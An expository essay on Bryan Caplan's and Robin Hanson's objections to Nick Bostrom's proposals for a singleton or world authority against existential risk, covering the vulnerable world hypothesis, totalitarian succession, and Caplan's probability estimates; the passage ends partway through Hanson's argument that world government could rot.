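# Libertarian economists' objections to world government as protection against catastrophe

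## The case for a single world authority against catastrophe

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that the gravest dangers of the next century or two come from technology, and that it would be misguided to put the total chance of such a disaster below 25 percent. Since then, he and other writers have argued that independent states may be unable to manage these dangers and that humanity may need an authority above all states. A few libertarian economists, who distrust state power and prefer voluntary exchange and competition, replied that such an authority would itself be a catastrophic risk.

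The main replies came from Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, who both made their careers at George Mason University in Virginia. Caplan studies why voters hold mistaken beliefs, and Hanson is best known for work on markets in which people bet on future events. Both belonged to the same small circle as Bostrom. Hanson commented on a draft of Bostrom's 2002 paper, which also cites Hanson's model of space colonization. Caplan wrote on the economics blog Econlib (2005) that Bostrom and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković had asked him to contribute a chapter to a book they were editing. In that chapter, the last in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan warned that a world government could turn into a lasting tyranny. Hanson's chapter, *Catastrophe, social collapse, and human extinction* (2008), examined how societies fall apart after a disaster and proposed permanently inhabited refuges,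 perhaps in a deep mineshaft, from which survivors could repopulate the world. The editors wrote that one can favor new forms of global governance and still regard global totalitarianism as a legitimate concern.

### Why separate states might fail

The case for a world authority rests on two ideas from ordinary economics. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision, such as the smoke that drifts from a factory over its neighbors. A public good, such as national defense, is something that everybody enjoys whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. In both cases, the people deciding have little reason to count the effects on others. Suppose a worldwide watch for new diseases costs $10 billion a year and is worth $1 billion to each of a hundred countries. Together they gain $90 billion by running it, but a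 country that pays for it alone loses $9 billion. Each country does best when the others pay, a problem economists call free riding. Within a country, the standard solution is a government that taxes everyone and supplies the good, but there is no such government above countries.

Bostrom described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good in this sense, and wanted some institution to share out the cost. But he did not think cost was the only difficulty. He imagined that assemblers, hypothetical machines that build objects atom by atom, could make self-replicating robots able to consume the biosphere, and that such robots were much easier to build than any defense against them. A ban that most countries honored would then give little safety, because one careless country could cause the catastrophe. Bribing the holdouts might fail too, since each would have a reason to demand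 more. Bostrom concluded that in such an extreme case the other states should press the holdouts to join and, if that failed, use force, even against a country that had attacked nobody.

### The singleton

A more permanent arrangement could settle such conflicts before they led to war. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers compete and none can overrule the rest.

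The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no rival could resist, or a moral code that everyone has an interest in obeying because everyone else enforces it. It would not have to run people's lives, and might only guarantee a few background conditions while containing as much variety as a liberal democracy does. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

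All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's leading example is the arms race, in which each rival keeps pouring resources into weapons for fear of being the only one to stop, though none becomes safer. The race wastes resources even when no war follows, and with powerful enough weapons a war could end in extinction. Another example, which he takes from Hanson's model, is a race to colonize space that would use up the resources the rivals are competing for. A singleton could also stop one state from using a technological lead to seize everything, and could change competitive pressures that would otherwise select against what people value.

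Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and regional alliances, and he expected the trend to continue. He also noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, so another catastrophe might hasten the process. The trend toward larger units is fairly weak evidence that a singleton will form, and no evidence that it would be good. To show that it would be good, one would have to identify a danger that only central control can address.

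### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," a 2018 working paper published in *Global Policy* in 2019, compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning partly harmful or mixed. None has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to draw. He adds that no ball can be put back, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

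Bostrom uses a thought experiment to show what a black ball might be like. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret. If a government closed its physics departments, every dismissed physicist would try to guess why, and scientists abroad would discover the method anyway. After the first few cities were destroyed, the authorities might try to confiscate glass and batteries, using informers, raids and summary executions. Bostrom considers this the optimistic scenario, because in the other one order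 collapses until nobody is left who can make a bomb.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the influenza of 1918 together killed less than half that share of the population. Bostrom deliberately chose a threshold far short of extinction because he thought even people who value privacy or national sovereignty would give up a good deal of either to avoid destruction on that scale.

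The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a forbidden act, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems where states' vital security interests are at stake.
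- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four ways civilization could be vulnerable. In Type 1, illustrated by "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people willing to destroy civilization, is enough to cause disaster. The harder the technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization probably would not last more than a few years.

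The argument rests mainly on the fact that a very unlikely act becomes likely when enough people are able to commit it. Suppose a billion people have the means to destroy a city, and each independently has a one in a hundred million chance of doing so in a given year. The expected number of attacks that year is ten, and the chance of none is (1 − 10⁻⁸) raised to the power 10⁹, or about one in 22,000. These figures are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how many people would really have the means.

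Type 2a concerns a handful of powerful actors with strong incentives to do something terrible. During the Cold War, each superpower hid nuclear missiles in submarines so that the other could not disarm it by striking first. In the "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Only the side that attacks first survives, so mutual fear could push two governments into a war that neither wants.

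In Type 2b, a great many people each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius, instead of the roughly three in current forecasts. No single driver or farmer does noticeable harm, and each gains from continuing to emit. He guesses that saving less than 1 percent of their income might be enough to tempt half the world's population to act this way.

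In Type 0, people cause the catastrophe by mistake, not through malice or a failure to coordinate. For example, a physics experiment might turn ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consume the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that calculations can contain hidden errors, as they did before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

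### Two remedies

Bostrom considers two milder responses before central control. He thinks stopping invention altogether is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He recommends slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research, but this only buys time if defense stays harder than attack. Changing people's motives helps little against Type 1. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to make a new technology fatal, and the number could be anywhere from one to thousands, a range in which a factor of two makes little difference.

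That leaves preventive policing and global governance. For the first, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. He says the name's Orwellian ring is intentional. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious scenes go to human officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output.

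Global governance means the ability to make states cooperate even when cooperation goes against their vital interests. A world authority could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspect every country, or keep its own arsenal to guard against states that cheat. The hypothesis does not even require the authority to be legitimate, since one superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

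The usefulness of preventive policing and global governance varies with the type of danger. Type 1 mainly requires preventive policing. It also requires global governance if any state declines to police its own people, because the plague could begin in a single unwatched country. Only global governance will work against Type 2a, and better domestic surveillance might make matters worse by strengthening governments that are preparing for war. Type 2b also mostly requires global governance. Polluters are easy to see and a state can punish them afterwards, but some states will free ride on the efforts of others. Neither remedy directly addresses Type 0. More caution could help, provided that less cautious actors do not then go ahead with the same technology.

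Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because treaties take decades and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. The Cold War powers knew for forty years that they could annihilate each other and still did not disarm. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and that someone could use the system to impose totalitarian rule, but suggests that technical safeguards might reduce that risk.

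### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom says he is not calling for world government. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether this reason outweighs the reasons on the other side. He also has only two narrow capacities in mind, which are stopping acts that nearly everyone condemns and settling the few international conflicts that could devastate civilization.

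He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them already well known, and he warns readers not to take his brevity as a sign that the objections are weak. He does note that surveillance could protect despots from revolt or help an intolerant majority crush dissent. A world government would also be a single point of failure, and if it fell to a bad ideology, it might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He expressed the same fear in earlier papers, and his 2002 catalogue of existential risks included a repressive world government.

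The two sides share more premises than one might expect. Bostrom shows that a capacity to prevent catastrophe would be valuable if some technology gives small groups the power to cause one. Whether small groups are gaining such power is an empirical question that his thought experiments cannot settle. He also concedes, in a note, that either remedy could in theory make civilization more vulnerable. How likely that is depends on how the people in charge would behave, and the economists have most to say about that.

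### Officials and exits

Public choice economics assumes that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives, as buyers and sellers do. An agency whose budget grows with a threat has reason to describe the threat as large. A lobby that stands to gain millions will work harder than the taxpayers who each lose a few dollars. Public choice economists want to compare a flawed market with the state that officials would actually run, and they object that the textbook case for government compares it with a state that does what the textbook prescribes. Of a world authority, they would ask what its staff would gain by using their powers well, and who could stop them if they did not. Bostrom grants that an institution so far from the people it governs may be especially prone to drift from the public interest. But he had also cautioned in the singleton paper against assuming that every singleton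 would be rigid and eager to expand its own powers, like a large human bureaucracy, since a superintelligent machine might not be.

Exit is the ability to leave a government one dislikes, taking one's capital along. It restrains rulers even when few people move, because a ruler who overtaxes or mistreats the population risks losing workers and investment to other countries. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan gives this as one reason to keep governments in competition. Another is that people can see which policies work when countries try different ones. Bostrom accepts most of this. He had written that in a divided world, a badly run state may lose people to emigration, fall behind its rivals, or face reformers who can point to a happier society abroad, and that none of these protections would work under a bad singleton. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep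 a variety of societies within it. People could then still move between those societies, but only as long as the singleton allowed it.

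## Bryan Caplan's warning that world government could become permanent tyranny

Caplan also wants governments to compete because competition makes it harder for a tyranny to last, though he admits this benefit is less visible than the ability to leave a country or compare policies. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" is almost entirely about this. In 2018 he told 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers, that he wrote it because the history of totalitarianism had long interested him.

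Caplan uses "totalitarianism" to mean something rarer and worse than ordinary dictatorship. An authoritarian ruler wants to stay in power, while a totalitarian one also wants to turn people with selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. Hardly anyone wants to change that much, so the regime has to threaten harsh punishment and carry it out on a huge scale. Some people could not comply, because an aristocrat cannot acquire working-class parents and a Jew cannot become an "Aryan," and these regimes imprisoned or killed them. Caplan uses estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. He thinks only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to hold power. He told 80,000 Hours that merely authoritarian rule worries him much less, because people have lived under it for most of history and their lives have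 still had meaning.

Totalitarian governments are also bad at foreseeing trouble, since nobody wants to bring the leader bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Yet he got nuclear weapons remarkably quickly by putting them ahead of everything else in the economy. Caplan concludes that such regimes are less likely to foresee a disaster but in some ways better equipped to deal with one they take seriously. Their poor foresight should worry anyone who wants a world authority as protection against catastrophe, because a world tyranny might miss the dangers that the authority was meant to prevent.

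### Why the worst regimes softened

Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own citizens after Stalin died in 1953, and China began moving toward a market economy soon after Mao died in 1976. Caplan thinks the world was mostly lucky that totalitarianism did not last longer in these countries. If something in totalitarianism made it short-lived, he reasons, it would hardly count as a global catastrophic risk. He grants that there are few cases to learn from, and he counts the fall of the Soviet bloc as only one because the collapses were so closely connected.

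Caplan calls it fundamentally incorrect to think that these systems ended because they worked so badly. Stalin and Mao were very secure while they starved millions of people to death, and conditions were comparatively good by the time reforms began. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. It took a world war to remove him, and his generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life. These cases are good evidence that misery alone does not bring a regime down, but weaker evidence that a regime can stay totalitarian indefinitely, because the famines happened while Stalin and Mao were still alive and in charge.

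In both communist countries, the leader changed. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, released most of the slave laborers and let anti-Stalinist writers publish some of their work. This demoralized the party faithful, who now heard from their own leaders that Stalin had been a tyrant. Khrushchev's colleagues eventually removed him and stopped the public discussion of the party's "mistakes," but they did not bring back mass killing. As they aged, they found it increasingly hard to pick a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they settled on Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms snowballed. The Soviet satellite states collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, in effect privatized farming, and made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan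 no longer counts it as totalitarian.

Caplan thinks the ruling parties could have prevented much of this. The Politburo, the Soviet party's top committee, could have considered only hard-liners for leader in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed, but neither put holding power above everything else. This argument assumes that individual rulers matter a great deal, as Caplan believes. He told 80,000 Hours that within weeks of Stalin's death, the leadership made changes that Stalin would have shot people for suggesting. Andrea Kendall-Taylor found in *When Dictators Die* that an autocrat's death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does not tend to lead to a new regime. That finding qualifies Caplan's premise but doesn't refute it, because Khrushchev and Deng both kept the regime and changed what it did.

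Caplan argues that totalitarian governments softened mainly because their new leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. These governments limited contact with foreigners, but news leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves. In time they lost faith in their own system.

Caplan's argument depends on the claim that comparison with freer countries led communist leaders to relax their rule, but he offers little direct evidence for it. The claim fits Gorbachev and Deng better than Khrushchev. Men who had served under Stalin had a strong reason to end the terror whatever was happening abroad, because it might have killed them next. The officials of a world tyranny would have the same reason. If fear for their own lives was enough to make Soviet leaders relent in the 1950s, a world government might relent too, even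 with no freer country for comparison. But the Soviet Union remained a police state under Khrushchev's successors for the next two decades, so a similar softening of a world government would offer little reassurance.

If a totalitarian regime opens its country to the outside world, its future leaders lose faith. It can try to prevent this by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did when they became "hermit kingdoms." Caplan thinks isolation can add a few generations to a regime's life, but it also weakens the country. Totalitarian countries have trouble coming up with new ideas, and one that cannot borrow them from abroad will fall behind its neighbors until they can overthrow its government at little risk to themselves.

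Caplan has since acknowledged that nuclear weapons weaken the second half of the dilemma. In an interview on the Utilitarian Podcast, he said that North Korea's arsenal might give its dictatorship "near immortality," and he put an 80 percent chance on Kim Jong-un ruling until he dies. A country that can deter invasion does not have to keep up with other countries. A very long tyranny may therefore not require a world state, although one isolated country with nuclear weapons would leave most of humanity free.

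A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to visit and no foreign ideas to borrow. With no rival to overtake it, its economy and science could stagnate safely. Caplan thinks stagnation would even help the regime, because a rule against all change is easier to apply correctly than a rule against only threatening changes.

A few totalitarian states that divided the world among them could achieve much the same thing. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three such states fight a perpetual war, and each has to keep pace only with two equally stagnant rivals. The danger to all three would be secession, since one breakaway country that liberalized would make the rest look bad. Orwell also suggested that the states help sustain one another, because an external enemy keeps ideological fervor alive.

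Caplan finds this last idea interesting, but it counts against his main fear, since a single world government would have no foreigners to fight. When he announced the chapter on Econlib in October 2005, a reader named Herb Kahler commented that a would-be despot needs a foreign enemy as an excuse for extraordinary powers, and that under a planned and democratic world constitution he would have neither the excuse nor an army. Stalin, however, treated many people at home as enemies. Another reader, James, answered Kahler that governments already disregard their constitutions readily and would do so even more if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

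### Technologies that would solve the succession problem

If succession is the weak point, the technologies to fear are the ones that help a regime control who rules next. Better surveillance is low on Caplan's list because dissent among ordinary people was never the main threat. The telescreen in *1984*, a two-way television through which the police watch the viewer, would make that dissent easier to root out, but Caplan concludes from the years after Stalin that a government can already keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Skeptics inside the party who had kept their doubts quiet were the ones who undid the Soviet system.

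If Caplan is right, Bostrom's wearable "freedom tag" would do little to prolong a regime that people were already afraid to defy. It would be more useful for monitoring senior officials, though a patient skeptic who never voiced doubts could still rise to the top.

A closet skeptic could not rise to the top of the ruling party if it could read his mind. Caplan imagines that brain scans might one day expose such skeptics, or that new psychiatric drugs might make people docile without noticeably reducing their output. Political orientation is also partly heritable, so a relatively moderate regime might use genetic tests to keep people with a bent for critical thinking out of the party. A more ambitious one could sterilize or kill the carriers of "anti-party" genes, or take over reproduction completely and raise loyal citizens in state orphanages. After a while, a skeptic would be extremely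 unlikely to reach the top.

Life extension would make succession rare. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. He told 80,000 Hours that Stalin had sponsored research into making himself immortal, and gave 80 percent odds that Stalin would still be ruling the Soviet Union if the research had succeeded. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, mentioned work by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that longer lives would lengthen dictatorships only moderately, because dictators often lose power before they grow old. Caplan replied that hard-core totalitarian rulers are different. The one exception he could think of was Pol Pot in Cambodia, who had no nuclear weapons and lost power to a Vietnamese invasion.

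Technology can also work against tyrants. Critics of Orwell have pointed out that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organize. Caplan accepts this and says future effects are hard to predict. Genetic screening, for example, might prevent the birth of the next Stalin instead of the next dissident. He still expects technology to eventually provide what totalitarianism needs to be stable. Such a regime might be less violent than those of the last century, because a population bred or drugged into docility, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, would want to do what the government asked.

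### How fear of catastrophe could bring one about

In 2008 Caplan saw no realistic threat of world government for the time being, since the recent trend was toward secession. But he thought it likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. His model was the European Union, which had brought countries with a long history of war perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest. If the Union combined free trade inside its borders with tariffs against outsiders, other regions would have reason to form their own trading blocs. These blocs might grow into political unions, as the European one did, and the unions might eventually merge.

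Global problems could be a second path to world government. A treaty on one environmental problem leaves the others unsolved, so governments might prefer a single treaty that binds them to a common policy, and then use economic pressure to force holdouts to join. Because almost everything a modern economy does affects the environment, an agency powerful enough to enforce such a treaty would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Caplan thinks this would make world government substantially more likely, though not inevitable.

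Caplan has since changed his mind about how a world government might come about. On the Utilitarian Podcast, he said it would be amazing if anyone could unite the world without a third world war, given how little some countries will cooperate on even now, and added that there are many more countries than there were fifty years ago. His view of what a world government would lead to had changed little. He said that a crushing and stagnant tyranny is "super unlikely" with many centers of power, and that a world government would raise the risk from really slight to at least medium.

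The other political danger is ideological. Every totalitarian movement has taught that something about the world is intolerable and that people must end it by any means necessary. For the communists it was private ownership of the means of production, and for the Nazis it was the decay of the Aryan race. Caplan concludes that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes in a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. He mentions extreme pessimism about the environment as one possible basis for a "Green totalitarianism." But a movement to save humanity from extinction fits the description at least as well. In a scenario Caplan calls particularly scary, exaggerated fears of doomsday become the reason for creating a world government, which then turns totalitarian. This could happen even if none of the feared technologies ever appeared.

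Caplan concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he argues that people are bad at telling when this is the case. Few of the problems that seemed intolerable in the last century were. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty often grew rich gradually, while those that took drastic action against it often stifled growth and sometimes caused famine.

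Poverty is a convenient example for Caplan, because a poor country has decades to find out that patience works. Bostrom's "black ball" technologies would not allow that time. A survey of past alarms also cannot include one that ended in extinction, because nobody would be left to conduct it. The record therefore gives good reason to distrust people who demand emergency powers, but much less reason to think that every alarm about a new technology will prove false.

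### Caplan's remedies

Caplan does not want to stop the technologies he fears. He thinks that preventing the development of anything with market demand is extremely difficult, and that the direct benefits of these technologies are enormous. He says it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk that the secret police will murder them in a thousand years. He recommends letting individuals use new technology freely and heavily scrutinizing governments that want to use it.

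Caplan's main example is genetic engineering. He agrees with critics that both private and government use start down a slippery slope. Parents allowed to screen for defects will soon want to screen for intelligence, and a government allowed to screen out violent temperaments will be tempted to screen for conformity. But parents want different things for their children, so he argues that private choice would lead to a healthier, smarter version of today's varied population, while government control could lead to a uniform and obedient one. He repeated this passage in a later blog post, *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, and compared genetic engineering with contraception, which he considers sinister only when the state decides who uses it.

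His political remedy is to preserve many independent countries, and he tries to separate this from nationalism. He considers xenophobia the main barrier to world government today, but a weak argument against it. He writes that there would be good reasons to avoid political centralization even if everyone in the world shared a culture. Countries could still gain from trade, because each can drop its own tariffs without a treaty.

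Free trade is an unusually easy case, however, because a country that abolishes its tariffs gains whatever other countries do, at least in the standard economic analysis. Countries that pay for worldwide disease surveillance or scrap their nuclear weapons are not guaranteed to gain if others don't do the same. Caplan's chapter has no comparable solution for those problems, which led Bostrom to the idea of a world authority.

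Caplan might answer that international bodies have not solved these problems either. He told 80,000 Hours that he could not think of a case in which the United Nations did much to reduce tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that the arms-control agreements that mattered were basically between two countries. Wiblin, the interviewer, disagreed and thought that international institutions and norms had reduced the risk of war quite a lot. Caplan accepted the World Trade Organization as a good counterexample, at least on trade. Even if he is right about the United Nations, its weakness is poor evidence about what a world government could do, because the United Nations cannot make a great power obey.

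Caplan's last proposal is to teach people the history of totalitarianism. The public knows about Hitler's crimes but much less about those of Lenin, Stalin and Mao, and he wants historians to show the connection between centralized power and totalitarianism, as Holocaust historians did for racial hatred and genocide. By 2018 he was less hopeful about this. He had just written a book arguing that students rarely apply what they learn, and he told 80,000 Hours that people who know history usually use it for their own purposes. His practical advice was to vote for boring candidates with no new ideas.

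### The exchange with Bostrom

Caplan answers two of Bostrom's objections in a footnote. In correspondence, Bostrom had suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. This would be true if a world tyranny could come from outside that government, because a democratic authority that already controlled the world's major weapons could stop a conqueror, whereas a divided world might not.

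Caplan replies that major steps toward world government will happen democratically or not at all, so any world government will begin as a democracy. He sees at least a modest chance that it would then turn totalitarian, with no free country left as a safety valve. On this view, a totalitarian world government could arise only from a democratic one, so creating a democratic one would introduce the danger it was meant to prevent.

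The reply holds only if there is no undemocratic route to world government, but Bostrom had described one in his paper on the singleton. A country that made a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or atom-by-atom manufacturing might gain a decisive lead and use it to keep everyone else from catching up. Caplan thinks this is highly implausible because, with modern communications, the leader could not keep its monopoly long enough to rearrange world politics.

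The early history of nuclear weapons supports Caplan. The United States alone had them from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it did not use those four years to unify the world. But Caplan's argument is mainly about keeping a secret. Rivals may know how a technology works and still need years to build the factories for it, and a leading country willing to attack those factories does not need secrecy. How long its lead would have to last depends on how fast it could turn that lead into control. In a 2024 overview, 80,000 Hours took the possibility seriously and noted that some researchers expect the first country with superintelligent AI to be capable of world domination.

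If Bostrom is right about this, leaving the world divided also carries a risk of world tyranny. A careful comparison has to count that risk, but Caplan counts almost none of it.

### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan thinks people argue more clearly when they attach numbers to their fears, even rough ones. He asks how likely it is that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He says 5 percent, and then gives four figures for particular circumstances:

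- 3 percent if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to use it as they like
- 10 percent if the same technology arrives with extensive government regulation
- 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall during the next thousand years
- 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one

By these figures, the number of countries affects the risk far more than the regulation of genetic screening does. Regulating screening roughly triples the risk, while moving from many countries to one multiplies it by 250.

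The numbers also show how likely Caplan thinks unification is. Suppose that a world tyranny can arise only after all countries have merged. The overall probability is then the chance of a merger times the chance of tyranny given a merger:

0.05 = P(merger) × 0.25, so P(merger) = 0.20

One chance in five is an upper limit, because Caplan gives no figure for intermediate cases, such as a world in which the number of countries falls to ten. Any risk of tyranny in those cases would account for part of the overall 5 percent. If the intermediate cases had a 40 percent chance of happening and carried a 5 percent risk of tyranny, the chance of a full merger would be only about 12 percent.

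This is hard to reconcile with his statement on the previous page that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means a better than even chance, a 25 percent risk after the merger gives an overall risk above 12.5 percent, more than twice his estimate. Perhaps he was picturing a world government over nominally independent members, like the European Union, but then the number of countries is a poor measure of the danger.

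*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 overview by 80,000 Hours, puts the risk at less than 1 percent over roughly the next century, well below Caplan's 5 percent, because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be truly perpetual. Caplan's figure, though, is for a tyranny that lasts at least a thousand years, a less demanding condition than perpetual rule. The two estimates are also closer than they look, since a 5 percent risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5 percent per century. Neither figure rests on much data, and Caplan says that his involves guesswork.

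### How much safety would justify the risk

Caplan's figures can be used to calculate how much a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worth the danger of tyranny. Suppose that merging all countries would itself raise the risk of a lasting tyranny from 0.1 to 25 percent, an increase of 24.9 percentage points, and that such a tyranny would be *w* times as bad as extinction. If nothing else mattered, the merger would be justified only if it cut the chance of extinction over the same period by more than 24.9 × *w* percentage points. The last column below shows the required reduction if the merger causes only half of the increase.

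| Weight on tyranny (*w*) | Cut in extinction risk needed, full effect | Cut needed, half the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 12.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 1 | 24.9 points | 12.5 points |

The right weight for a tyranny relative to extinction depends mainly on what happens after it ends. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's chances for a worthy future, and as a dark age if those chances remain once it ends. A thousand years of tyranny followed by recovery would be horrible for the people who lived through it, but someone who cares mostly about the very long future might weight it at well under 0.1. A tyranny that lasted until humanity died out would have a weight near 1, or more than 1 if life under it were worse than not existing. Caplan seems to have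 been drawn to both views. He wrote in the chapter that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and ten years later told 80,000 Hours that a tyranny of 1,000 or 10,000 years is "not bad" compared with extinction, though still a pretty bad outcome.

The first column of results almost certainly rests on a misreading of Caplan's numbers, which estimate how likely tyranny is in a world where countries have merged, not how much a merger would add to the risk. People die more often in hospitals than at home, mostly because sick people go to hospitals. Similarly, some futures with only one country are ones in which a conqueror or a fanatical movement took over the world, so the tyranny came before the merger. If free countries agreed to unite in calm times, the risk might be much lower than 25 percent. This correction could be large if unification would take a world war, as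 Caplan later believed, but there is less room for it if unification will come democratically or not at all, as he believed earlier.

The 25 percent estimate could instead be too low for a world government formed early out of fear. If countries would normally merge only after centuries of growing trust, the estimate describes a fairly favorable case.

Whatever the weight, a world government cannot remove more extinction risk than there is. Bostrom judged in 2002 that the total existential risk is at least 25 percent. If the total is 25 percent, a world government would have to eliminate nearly all of it to justify a merger at a weight of 1, and about a tenth of it at a weight of 0.1. Someone who thinks the total is 1 percent would need a weight below 0.04 to favor a merger on the full-effect figures.

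Caplan thinks most of these risks are very small. In August 2008, after reading the finished book, he wrote on Econlib that it had not scared him. Only nuclear war gave him pause. It was not clear to him that any of the other risks, from asteroids to AI, threatened his life more than air travel does. He still thought they deserved study. If seven billion people face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk and each life is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $70 billion, so a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is worth $70,000. But he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that a crusade against global warming would end in totalitarianism, and he told readers who now feared for their own futures that they were taking him too seriously.

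Hanson asked in the comments whether any problem is worth losing sleep over, since lost sleep does not help. Another commenter objected that the end of civilization would not only kill people but also prevent a future that might last billions of years. Nearly all the victims of the thousand-year tyranny Caplan warns about would also be people not yet born, so a living person's chance of dying in a catastrophe is a poor measure of either danger.

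Still, the post helps explain why the trade looked so bad to him. If the chance of extinction really were one in a million per lifetime, the risk over a thousand years would be roughly 0.001 percent, about two thousand times too low to justify a merger even at a weight of 0.1. He makes an exception for nuclear war. He said on the Utilitarian Podcast that a full launch could plausibly kill billions, and that getting countries to do much about the danger seems intractable. If, as he now believes, it would take a world war to unite countries under one government, uniting them would not solve that problem.

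## Robin Hanson on how a world government could fail

Caplan warns about rulers who want total control, but Robin Hanson thinks a world government could end in catastrophe even if nobody in it wanted that control. In blog posts, he describes three ways this might happen: the government could slowly lose the ability to adapt, destroy civilization during a spell of bad judgment, or pursue the wrong goals very competently.

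In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson grants the usual benefits of a world government and adds wider standards and more trade and migration. He also lists the usual objections, along with the difficulty of getting a more diverse population to agree. To these objections he adds rot, which he thinks other writers had neglected.

### Rot

Some systems keep improving as they age, and others become rigid and eventually die. Software is Hanson's clearest example of the rigid sort. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware in a haphazard way, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work than the last, and people make fewer of them. Programmers can tidy the program's structure ("refactor" it), but this only delays the decline. Organizations almost always end up replacing a large system with one written from scratch.

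Hanson sees something similar in law, where codes grow more complex and harder to change, although a ruler sometimes simplifies one, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Industries stop innovating when a handful of firms dominate them, or when regulators everywhere impose the same strict rules, which he blames for the rising cost of nuclear power. He contrasts these examples with the biosphere, which has accumulated innovations for as long as there has been life, and with industries in which many different firms compete.

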